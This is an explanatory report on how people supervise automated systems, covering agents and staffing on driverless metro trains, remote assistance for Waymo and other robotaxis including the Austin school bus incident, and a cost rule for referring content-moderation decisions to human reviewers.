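An agent looking along the train might have seen the problem. Agents normally work from a panel beside one of the doors. They close the other doors, look along the platform through the open one, and then close it. The agent at Bank was instead at the driving desk at the front, where he had to rely on screens at the end of the platform. He had gone there to watch the automatic driving because he thought it had a fault. He had not reported this to the control centre, and the recorded data showed no sign of one.

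The screens did not show the leading door because one of the cameras pointed the wrong way. The operator's inspectors had recorded the problem on 7 November, three months earlier. Later that month a technician reset the monitor, noted that the screen was working and took no further action. The technician had no authority to move the camera, which belonged to London Underground. The operator's system listed the defect as closed, and nobody went back to check whether the screens showed the leading door.

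The agent was responsible for both monitoring and the doors, and he put monitoring first. He was still a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, since the train could not leave until he pressed a button, but from the front he could not see what he was approving. The rules allowed an agent to work from the front for reasons such as crowding or bad weather, but RAIB found that none applied that evening.

Nobody else was well placed to help. The station had staff, but the operator did not require them to stand on the platform. The passenger was attached to the train and had four seconds to act, and the nearest emergency stop button was about 20 metres away. She might have freed herself if the door had held the cord less tightly. In RAIB's tests, pulling out a similar drawstring took about 100 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 10 kg. Pulling out cloth took more than 200 newtons, while London Underground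 allows no more than 90 in its own cloth test.

After the incident, the operator told RAIB that the camera now showed the leading door, and instructed agents at Bank to close the doors only from the door panels. This gives agents a direct view but puts them beside an open door, which in 2007 made it possible for the agent to end up outside the train. At the driving desk, the agent is certainly aboard but may not see the doors. If agents had to press a second time from inside the train, the door panel would be the better choice both for seeing the doors and for making sure the agent is aboard.

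### Station staff instead of attendants

Nuremberg retrained drivers as service staff when it automated metro trains. *AUTOMATION MYTH #1* (2021) describes them advising passengers and keeping watch in the stations, and stepping in quickly when a train has a problem. This keeps staff close to passengers without assigning each employee to one train.

On the Docklands network, putting one person at each of the 45 stations would take nearly as many staff as putting one on each of the 50 or so trains at peak times. In the evening, if only 25 trains were running, staffing every station would take more people than staffing every train. The savings come when each person covers several stations. With three stations each, 15 people could cover the network, but some passengers would wait longer for help.

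A passenger who falls ill on a moving Docklands train will soon be at a platform, because the train averages 30 km/h and takes about two minutes to get from one station to the next. An attendant on board may not be much quicker if the cars have no connecting doors and the attendant is in a different car from the passenger. Help takes longer to reach a train stuck between stations. Walking 450 metres along the track takes about six minutes at a normal pace, and nobody can start until the controller has stopped other trains and made the track safe. The walk could take much longer on a line with long tunnels.

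Platform staff can also help free a passenger trapped in the doors, which a person inside the train may not be able to do. In November 2024 an Elizabeth line train at Ealing Broadway dragged a passenger about 12 metres by the hand, and another passenger and a member of platform staff pulled the person free, according to RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026). Such a rescue depends on luck as much as staffing, since someone has to be standing near the right door.

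Combining duties may make these jobs more satisfying. Community of Metros, a group of metro operators that compare their performance, reports that at one metro, the staff with the widest mix of tasks were absent less. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single metro, and the people who took on mixed roles may already have been more motivated.

### Remote operators and empty trains

Another option is to use the driver's skills in a control centre. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024), in *Automation in Railway*, describe a prototype workplace at the German Aerospace Center for a remote train operator who looks after all the trains in one area. If a train stops because of a door fault or animals on the track, the operator receives a request to take over. The operator drives the train using live video from its front, then returns it to automatic control once it is clear of the problem.

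This is exception handling, and one person can do it for many trains. But if the operator does nothing else, the long waits between requests can be as monotonous as working in a GoA2 cab. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich suggest giving remote operators some of the dispatcher's work, and perhaps some ordinary driving, to keep them occupied and in practice.

A remote operator also can't force a jammed door or reassure passengers face to face. If a fault needs someone on the spot and no staff are aboard, a technician has to travel to the train, which can cause long delays. For that reason, the German researchers are also studying a "train attendant plus", who stays with the passengers but can drive the train from a tablet after a failure. The Docklands agent already does much the same job with older controls. An attendant who rarely drives could also get help from a remote operator who drives more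 often.

A fully unattended line runs trains with no driver or attendant. Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* argues that this saves on staff and lets the operator put extra trains into service as soon as demand rises. On the Docklands railway, an extra train needs an extra agent. With no staff aboard, the control centre or the automatic system has to detect and manage emergencies. Unattended operation makes most sense where stations are close together, barriers keep people off the track and staff can reach any train quickly. Even then, some operators may choose to put staff in the carriages.

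### What passengers prefer

Most passengers seem to want staff aboard. Dressler and colleagues described the four grades of automation to 519 people in 23 European countries and asked which they would find most acceptable.

| Grade | Staff aboard | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver drives | 10% |
| GoA2 | Driver supervises | 36% |
| GoA3 | Attendant, no driver | 47% |
| GoA4 | None needed | 7% |

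So 93% chose a grade with at least one member of staff on the train. Yet when asked whether they would rather have a human or a machine drive the train, 53% had no preference and only 35% chose the human. Many passengers apparently don't mind who drives as long as there are staff on board. Earlier studies that Dressler and colleagues reviewed suggest this is because people worry about being alone during an assault or an illness and don't trust help from a distance.

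Most of the respondents had probably never used a driverless train. Only about 37% had tried any kind of autonomous transport, and the earlier studies suggest that people become more accepting once they have. Nearly half the sample lived in southern Europe, and some respondents volunteered through social media while the rest came from a paid panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for European passengers in general.

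Of the benefits they hoped for from automation, the same respondents rated longer operating hours and more frequent trains highest, followed closely by lower fares. An operator can provide all of these more easily if each extra train does not need an extra person. The survey did not include a choice between having an attendant and, say, having a train every three minutes instead of every five, a choice that a railway with a fixed budget may have to make.

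### Cost, safety and jobs

Almost every mass transit system in the United States still requires an operator aboard, though Honolulu already has a driverless line. ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes two other cities that want driverless trains. Los Angeles is studying a fully automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains. In Washington, the Metro board backed a plan in April to upgrade the Red Line for nearly $1 billion, including barriers that keep passengers off the tracks. Trains there could run without anyone in the cab as early as 2033.

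Supporters point to the many cities abroad that run unattended trains, and to robotaxis, which face far more obstacles than a train on its own track. They expect labour savings to repay the investment eventually, but how long that takes depends on what happens to the staff. Ignoring interest, a railway would have to save about $33 million a year to recover $1 billion in 30 years. At an assumed cost of $130,000 a year per operator, that means cutting about 250 posts. Every operator who moves to a platform or a carriage instead of leaving reduces the saving. But the barriers should also prevent some deaths and delays, so staff savings don't have to cover the full cost.

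The safety argument in Washington goes back to a 2009 Red Line collision that killed nine people. The NTSB blamed a maintenance problem in the automatic signalling that keeps trains apart. Metro turned off automatic driving after the crash and has restored it only in the past two years. Its chief executive, Randy Clarke, says the signalling fault had nothing to do with the automatic driving. Opponents can reasonably reply that a driverless train depends even more on its signalling. But Metro has always had operators on its trains, so having a person at the front did not prevent the crash. Clarke also says Metro will still need people to maintain the tracks and respond to emergencies, even if it doesn't need them to drive.

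In Britain, a dispute over running trains without a guard has delayed passenger service on the East West Rail line between Oxford and Milton Keynes. Builders handed over the line in December 2024, but Chiltern Railways has still not started its passenger service there. The trains will have drivers, and under the disputed arrangement, called driver-only operation, the driver alone checks that it is safe to close the doors. Bestwick (2026), in *First fare-paying passengers to use railway after union dispute stalled opening*, reported in late November that the first paying passengers would be on another company's trains, diverted around engineering work.

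The Rail, Maritime and Transport union (RMT) argues that the second person's role is critical to safety and that driver-only operation would weaken standards. Its members at Chiltern went on strike on 10 and 17 October 2026, and the union wants guarantees that the company will keep their roles on the new line. The Department for Transport says it is supporting Chiltern's work with the unions, and stresses the jobs and homes that the line could bring once services start. Chiltern has been publicly owned since September, so the government has a direct interest in the outcome.

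An industry figure interviewed by RailStaff argues that automation has generally removed routine work and let staff concentrate on more valuable tasks, and that companies can manage the change if they involve everyone early. Nuremberg's retrained drivers fit that description. Employees still have reason to ask for a written commitment to such work, because an operator that counts on lower staff costs cannot also find a new job for everyone. Some unions are preparing for automation before it has been proposed. *Public transport drivers tease out how to respond to a future* (Tranum, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a Dublin seminar where a couple of dozen bus, train and tram drivers discussed automation, although the Irish government says it has no current plans to introduce it.

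Door accidents give each side some support. RAIB's report on Bank includes several earlier cases, among them one at Holborn on the London Underground in 2014, when a member of staff caught a passenger as a train dragged her by her scarf. But a second person helps only if they check the doors. In 2013 a train at Newcastle dragged a passenger by the wrist after the conductor failed to make the safety check, according to RAIB's *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station*. The accident at Bank also happened with an agent aboard. These cases support having someone with a clear view of every door who can stop the train from leaving. That could be a guard, a member of platform staff or a driver with good, well-maintained cameras.

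A separate argument for a second person during the journey is that a driver in a locked cab can do little to help with illness, disorder or evacuation. An operator and a union could list these duties separately and agree who does each one. They would also have to agree what happens when the second person does not turn up. The operator has to cancel the train unless the driver or the machine can cover that person's safety-critical duties alone.

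## Answer a vehicle's request for help from a distance

The remote train operator in the German prototype takes control of a stopped train and drives it. At most robotaxi companies, the car keeps driving itself, and a person in an office answers its queries or suggests a route. The industry calls this remote assistance.

Much of what the public knows about this remote help comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who sent questions to seven companies in February 2026. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied for Waymo. The companies were writing to a critic, so the letters are more useful on how the systems should work than on how often they fail.

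### One request through Waymo's system

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a similar example. The request goes through these steps:

1. The car's software finds the scene ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of question. Until then, nobody has been watching the car.
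3. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. A question appears on the screen, such as which lane the cones are meant to close.
5. The agent answers it. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to follow.
6. The software checks the advice against what the sensors now show, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
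7. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

McNamara gives an example of the sixth step from a Waymo video. An agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space and then rejoined the road as the agent proposed.

The average request takes "a matter of seconds". The software keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. An agent's answer affects the car only in the remaining cases, which the software could not settle alone, so the answer matters most when the software is least able to check it.

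### The other people behind the car

Waymo divides the human work among several groups. The table combines McNamara's letter with Waymo's help page for riders.

| Group | What starts the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | A request from the car | Answer questions, check whether the car is empty or clean, suggest paths |
| Event Response Team | A collision or other serious event | Talk to police and riders, collect data for regulators, arrange towing |
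| Rider support | An interrupted trip | Call the rider, explain what is happening, stay on the line |
| Roadside crew | A car that cannot continue | Reach the car, unlock it and get into the driver's seat |

The Event Response Team consists of Waymo's most experienced remote assistants, all in the United States. A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 illustrates the work after a collision. A nine-year-old got out of a car near a school and crossed quickly between queueing vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The agent had no part in the braking, and McNamara says Waymo does not design remote assistance to help avoid collisions.

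Rider support is a service role. Separating it from remote assistance lets one person study the road while another reassures the passenger, but the two have to keep each other informed. Tesla combines more of the work in one job. Its remote operators answer requests from the car, talk to riders over an audio link and can unlock the doors. This avoids a handoff, but an operator may have to calm a frightened rider while working out how to move the car.

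Neither arrangement puts anyone at the scene. Waymo tells riders that a roadside crew will arrive within a few minutes, which is fine for a flat tyre but may be too slow for a car blocking an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) drew attention to this limit after an incident at a shooting in Austin.

### Advice and remote driving

With remote assistance, the car's software decides how to steer and brake, even if it is following a path that a person drew, whereas with remote driving a person outside the car controls its movement directly. Remote assistance designs vary. At Motional, the car stops and sends a proposed plan, which a remote agent can approve or replace. At May Mobility, agents can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the car's normal pre-approved behaviour.

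Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has one tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move out of traffic at 2 mph. The car moves only a short distance, and the agent can choose only from set steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

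Tesla lets its operators do more. They can change a car's path or nudge it forwards or backwards, and as a last resort they can take direct control. They can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The system first checks the connection and the condition of the car. Tesla says this lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for the emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it.

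The difference in speed matters when a car is blocking something. Clearing a junction 100 feet across takes about 34 seconds at 2 mph and 7 seconds at 10 mph. Remote driving also works in some cases where the software can find no safe way to follow advice.

But remote driving needs a good video link for as long as the car is moving, and a person who can judge distance from a screen. It also gives hackers something to attack. Aurora built its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely, which protects them from hackers and from mistakes by its own staff. However, a truck that gets stuck may have to wait for someone to fetch it.

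Some companies in China seem to have chosen remote driving, also called teleoperation, instead. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, says that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use it.

### What each design asks of latency

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. It does not include the time the person spends thinking. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collected these one-way figures from the companies:

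| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 normally, 500 at worst |
| Waymo, from US centres | 150 |
| Waymo, from the Philippines | 250 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given |

A remote driver sees the video late, and the driver's command then takes time to reach the car. If each trip takes 150 milliseconds, the total delay is 300 milliseconds, and if each takes 250, the total is 500. The next table gives the distance a car covers in those times. Its last column adds one second for the driver to react, which is about what the operator in the Tempe crash needed. None of the figures includes braking distance.

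| Speed | Distance in 300 ms | Distance in 500 ms | Distance in 500 ms plus 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.9 feet | 1.5 feet | 4.4 feet |
| 10 mph | 4.4 feet | 7.3 feet | 22 feet |
| 30 mph | 13 feet | 22 feet | 66 feet |

At 2 mph, even a poor connection adds little risk. At 10 mph, the delay is a reason to be careful near pedestrians, and at 30 mph, remote driving seems hard to justify unless the car can brake by itself. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's latency matters most because it is the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving, but Tesla did not disclose the figure.

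The same delays hardly matter for advice. Using an agent in the Philippines instead of Michigan adds about a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. Most of the delay comes from the person looking at the scene and deciding. If that takes 8 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 4 feet per second moves 32 feet in that time. The car therefore has to check the advice against the current scene wherever the agent sits. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how much latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

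The report makes a stronger case about lost connections. Companies say that a car without a usable link will pull over or stop safely, but the report points out that this assumes the car can do so without advice. A car that has asked for help because cones and lorries surround it may have nowhere to pull over. The wait for a free agent can also be far longer than any network delay, as it was for many cars during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

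### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, picking up children. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended from the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

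The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. An empty Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction in the left-hand eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

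The Waymo car stopped, reached a safe waiting state and asked for help, as a designer of exception handling would want. Up to that point, it had done better than the human drivers around it. The mistake was in the answer it received from the person whose role was to prevent mistakes.

The NTSB has not explained the answer. As of September 2026, its account was still preliminary and did not give a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation now also includes a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, and Waymo refused.

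In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall for a software defect that could make its cars pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. In November 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to review whether the repair was adequate, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It would help to know how many of the cars in those incidents had asked an agent before passing the bus. A better school bus detector would not prevent a repeat of 12 January if a person's wrong answer could still override it.

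### How a yes-or-no answer can remove a useful doubt

The question on the agent's screen covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that the signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. The first two are reasons to drive on, but the third is a reason to stay stopped. The car could not distinguish between them from a one-word answer.

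The answer also removed the uncertainty that had made the car stop. Suppose that in 1,000 similar stops, 600 of the buses have their signals on, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time. They will wrongly say "No" for 30 of those 600 buses and rightly say "No" for 380 of the other 400. Of these 410 "No" answers, 30 are wrong, so a car that drives on after every "No" would pass a loading bus about one time in 14.

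These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published real ones, but the general point does not depend on them. If the car already has good reason to think the signals are on, a single "No" should make it less sure but not settle the question. If the car needed a "No" from two agents, both would be wrong about 0.4% of the time in the example, provided their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely when they are looking at the same video.

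A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be about to cross, rather than leaving it waiting behind a harmless bus. A better design would make it harder to release the car than to keep it waiting. It could ask separately about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arms, and offer "can't tell" as an answer. The car would move only if the agent confirmed that the lights were off and the arms folded. This would take a few seconds longer, and Waymo judges its agents partly on handling time, so it would have to make sure the extra time didn't count against them.

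Waymo's final safeguard is the software's ability to reject advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this safeguard, since the car followed unsafe guidance. The criticism is fair, but Waymo's claim may be narrower than it sounds. McNamara writes that the software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and the cyclist example involves an obstacle that the sensors could detect. In Austin, the agent answered a factual question instead of suggesting a path, and the lane ahead was probably clear. The software could have rejected the answer only by relying on its own reading of the signals over the agent's, and it presumably requested help because that reading was uncertain.

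Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the agent replied, which may also have misled the agent into thinking the signals were off. The NTSB has not said whether the traffic played any part. If it did, asking the agent directly about the stop arms might have helped, because the agent could not reliably answer that question from other drivers' behaviour.

### Frequency, location and licences

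One wrong answer is weak evidence of how good the agents are. If Waymo's cars asked the same question 10,000 times, one wrong answer would be an excellent record, but one in 50 would be alarming. Nobody outside the company can work out the rate, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help.

McNamara's reasons are that the raw number of requests would be misleading, because the software settles most of them before anyone answers, and that publishing it would reveal trade secrets to competitors. He adds that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. May Mobility also says that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional, which is slightly more open, says that help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. But that share could fall even if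 the total number of requests rose.

Waymo's first reason is an argument for publishing a different number. The company could report how many answers per million miles changed what a car did, and how many of those later turned out to be wrong. The public would learn much more from this than from the number of requests. It might still help competitors, so the companies are unlikely to publish it unless a regulator makes all of them do so. Waymo's figure of about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how busy the agents are.

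Markey also objects to agents working abroad. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use them, and about half of its agents are in the Philippines. Markey's office says this increases delays, exposes the work to foreign laws and creates cybersecurity risks. McNamara replies that network routes matter more than physical distance, and that Waymo's two US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The agents abroad use company devices and encrypted connections, and they do not handle the most complex events.

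The reply on latency is convincing for advice but not for remote driving. The security question is harder to judge from outside. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one site and looked at training and daily operations. This is useful evidence about procedures, but not about how often agents are wrong.

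The agents in the Philippines must hold a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. Markey's office thinks they should pass a US driving test. A test makes sense for some tasks, because an agent who proposes a path needs to know which manoeuvres are legal. But a licence is a rough measure of the skill that remote assistance requires. The agent in Austin was asked about what they could see, and a driving test would do little to improve that kind of answer. Motional employs a few agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, but they may be good at reading a street scene.

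The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so the case does not support the objection to overseas staff. Markey asks in his report whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence contributed. Waymo's usual delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, far too short to explain why the agent missed stop arms that were still out when the car drove off. An unusually bad connection could have frozen or blurred the picture, and the NTSB may still find that this happened.

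### Rules for remote assistants

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, they set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The department's summary does not list the number of requests for help among the new data, although a count of stuck vehicles would show some of the cases that remote assistance failed to solve.

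Since 1 July, police in California have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. If a regulator asked in each case whether the car had requested help and what the agent had answered, it could gradually build the record that the companies have kept private.

Remote assistance in robotaxis still has no federal standard. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and his office promised a bill on staff location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported in May that a separate bill on driverless trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers to be in the United States or its territories. At least one truck company has already chosen to use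 assistants based in the United States. FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* describes assistants who mainly talk to police and other emergency workers at the scene, and who can take limited actions with the truck.

Congress could also override state laws on autonomous vehicles through the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). If the bill passed with that provision, California might be left with no requirements for remote staff unless federal regulators wrote their own.

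On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too. To return, it must prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These conditions concern the car's own abilities and do not mention remote staff, so the restriction is only indirectly about remote assistance.

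Even so, confusing roadworks are Waymo's own example of when a car should ask for help. If the cars entered the closed lanes without asking, these were silent failures, and better agents would not have helped. If they asked and got a wrong answer, the remedy is better questions and better training. Investigators have several cases to check, because Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

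Asking for help is also harder on a freeway. If an answer takes 10 seconds, a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 950 feet before it arrives. The car would have to recognise the problem from that far away, plus its braking distance. Otherwise it has to slow down or stop among fast traffic while it waits.

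## Choose which cases go to a person

Robotaxi companies publish little about how their software determines when to request human help. Social media platforms use software to make a similar choice for millions of posts a day, either acting on a post automatically or passing it to a moderator. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish figures on the results, so outsiders can see more of them than they can for robotaxis.

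### From automatic removal to specialist review

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) covers July to December 2025 and describes how a video moves through the system:

1. Software checks the images, audio and text before the video goes live. If it finds nothing wrong, TikTok publishes the video.
2. If the software finds a violation with "a high degree of confidence", it removes the video automatically. TikTok does this in the clearest cases, such as nudity.
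3. If the software is less sure, it sends the video to a moderator, who removes it or lets it go live.
4. Specialist moderators handle difficult subjects such as misinformation. They have extra training and a database of claims that fact-checkers have already examined, and they can sometimes contact the fact-checkers directly.

A moderator may still review a video after it is published, either because users report it or because the software refers it for having a lot of views. Referral by views gives priority to possible harm rather than to doubt about whether a video breaks the rules, since a popular video does more damage if it does break them.

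Holding a video before it goes live is safe for viewers, although its creator may miss the moment for a topical joke. A reported video is already public, so more people see it with every hour of delay.

TikTok describes its threshold for automatic removal in words rather than as a number. Publishing an exact figure could help people evade the filter, but without one, nobody outside the company can tell how high the threshold is.

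In its EU report for the same six months, TikTok said it removed about 112 million pieces of content and that its software dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). It also said that 97.6% of the automated decisions were confirmed as correct. If the 93.8% applies to the removals, the software made about 105 million of them and people made the other 7 million or so. About 2.5 million of the software's removals would have been wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. The automated share rose slightly to 94.1% in the first half of 2026, according to a later article in Social Media Today (2026).

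The automated share is probably more reliable than the totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the platforms' reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. About 91% of TikTok's entries in the database were fully automated, close to the company's own figure. But the database held 169 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its own rules, while the company's report listed 259 million.

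### A speech flagged 45 times

On 16 May 2023 a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician speaking in parliament. He said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", according to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He included himself among those who should be sacrificed, and compared this to a myth in which ancient Egyptians killed people to stop the Nile from flooding. The arrest of Imran Khan, the former prime minister, a week earlier had set off mass protests nationwide. People shared the post about 20,000 times.

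Meta, which owns Facebook, bans calls for deadly violence but allows posts that report such calls to inform the public. The Oversight Board is an outside panel whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Its *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes what happened to the video.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated systems, June to September 2023 | Flagged the post 45 times and sent reports for review |
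| First ordinary reviewer | No violation |
| Second ordinary reviewer | Violation |
| Cross-check, a programme that gives some accounts an extra review | Marked the post for another look and left it up meanwhile |
| Meta's policy and subject experts | No violation |
| Oversight Board, April 2024 | Agreed with the experts |

Ordinary reviewers looked at only two of the 45 reports. That may have been reasonable, because 45 reports from the same company's software about the same words are much closer to one opinion than to 45. A queue that ranks posts by number of reports would give this post far too much weight.

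The two reviewers' disagreement was more informative. If two trained people apply the same rule to the same post and reach opposite answers, the case is hard for that kind of reviewer, and a third one would add little. But the post received another review because the outlet that posted it was in cross-check. Otherwise, the second reviewer's decision would probably have taken the video down. Sending every such disagreement to a specialist would also protect accounts without special status.

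The experts had more context. They considered the whole speech, the caption and the outlet's record, and noted that the outlet had no ties to the politician. Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale have difficulty telling a credible threat from heated rhetoric.

Leaving the video up turned out to be right, but if the speech had been a real call to kill people, it would have kept spreading during the review. The Board's ruling came on 4 April 2024, almost eleven months after the post and eight weeks after Pakistan's election. A final stage that slow can't settle an urgent case, though it can clarify a rule for later ones. Meta has to consider applying each ruling to identical posts in similar circumstances.

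### A rule for referring a case

Comparing costs gives a starting point for deciding when to refer a case to a person. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, *L* the loss from an error, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong.

If the machine acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person decides, the organisation pays *r* for the review and still expects to lose *hL* from the reviewer's mistakes. Referral is therefore cheaper when

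*pL* > *r* + *hL*

and dividing by *L* gives the rule:

**refer when *p* > *r*/*L* + *h***

Suppose a review costs $2, an error costs $200 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. Referring a case to a person is then worthwhile if the machine's chance of error is above 2/200 + 0.05, or 6%. At a 10% chance of error, letting the machine act alone costs $20 on average and referral costs $12. At 3%, letting it act alone costs $6, while referral still costs $12.

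The rule extends one from early work on machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow showed that a machine should decline to name a character when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. Here, the cost of declining is *r* + *hL*, which includes the reviewer's pay and mistakes.

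The next table shows the effect of those mistakes when the stakes are high. It adds a specialist who costs $40 a case and is wrong 1% of the time.

| Loss from an error | Refer to an ordinary reviewer above | Refer to a specialist above | Cheaper person to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 6% | 21% | Ordinary reviewer |
| $950 | 5.2% | 5.2% | No difference |
| $10,000 | 5.02% | 1.4% | Specialist |

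The ordinary reviewer's threshold never falls below 5%, however large the loss, because a person who is wrong 5% of the time can't improve on a machine that is wrong 4% of the time. The rule "A human must review all high-risk decisions" is therefore incomplete. In this example, cases with losses above $950 should go straight to the specialist, and sending them to the ordinary queue first could make the results worse.

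### Where the assumptions break down

The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 6 in 100 of the decisions with a 6% score are wrong. An organisation can test this by checking a sample of decisions at each score. Calibration on average is not enough, because software that works well in English may be overconfident in a language that was less common in its training data. The EU requires accuracy figures for each of its official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Overconfidence in one language could easily go unnoticed in those figures.

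The rule also assumes that all errors cost the same. Let *A* be the loss if the machine's wrong decision stands, and *B* the loss if a reviewer overturns a correct one. The same comparison then gives:

refer when *p* > (*r* + *hB*) / ((1 − *h*)*A* + *hB*)

Suppose leaving up a real threat costs $2,000 and removing a harmless post costs $200, with the review cost and error rate as before. If the machine is about to leave a post up, a 0.6% chance that it is a threat justifies a review. If the machine is about to remove a post, a review is justified only when the chance that the post is harmless reaches about 35%, because a reviewer will occasionally restore a real threat by mistake.

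The formula doesn't determine those dollar values. The Oversight Board thought political speech before an election deserved especially strong protection, which amounts to assigning a much larger loss to wrongful removal. If the two losses were swapped, a person would need to review far more of the machine's removals.

The assumption of a constant *h* is the least realistic of the three, because cases that confuse the software often confuse people too. In another matter that reached the Oversight Board, over posts about abortion, Gizmodo reported that six of the seven moderators made the wrong decision. Meta could not explain why, because it did not require reviewers to record their reasons. For posts like those, a threshold based on a 5% error rate would send cases to people who would probably get them wrong.

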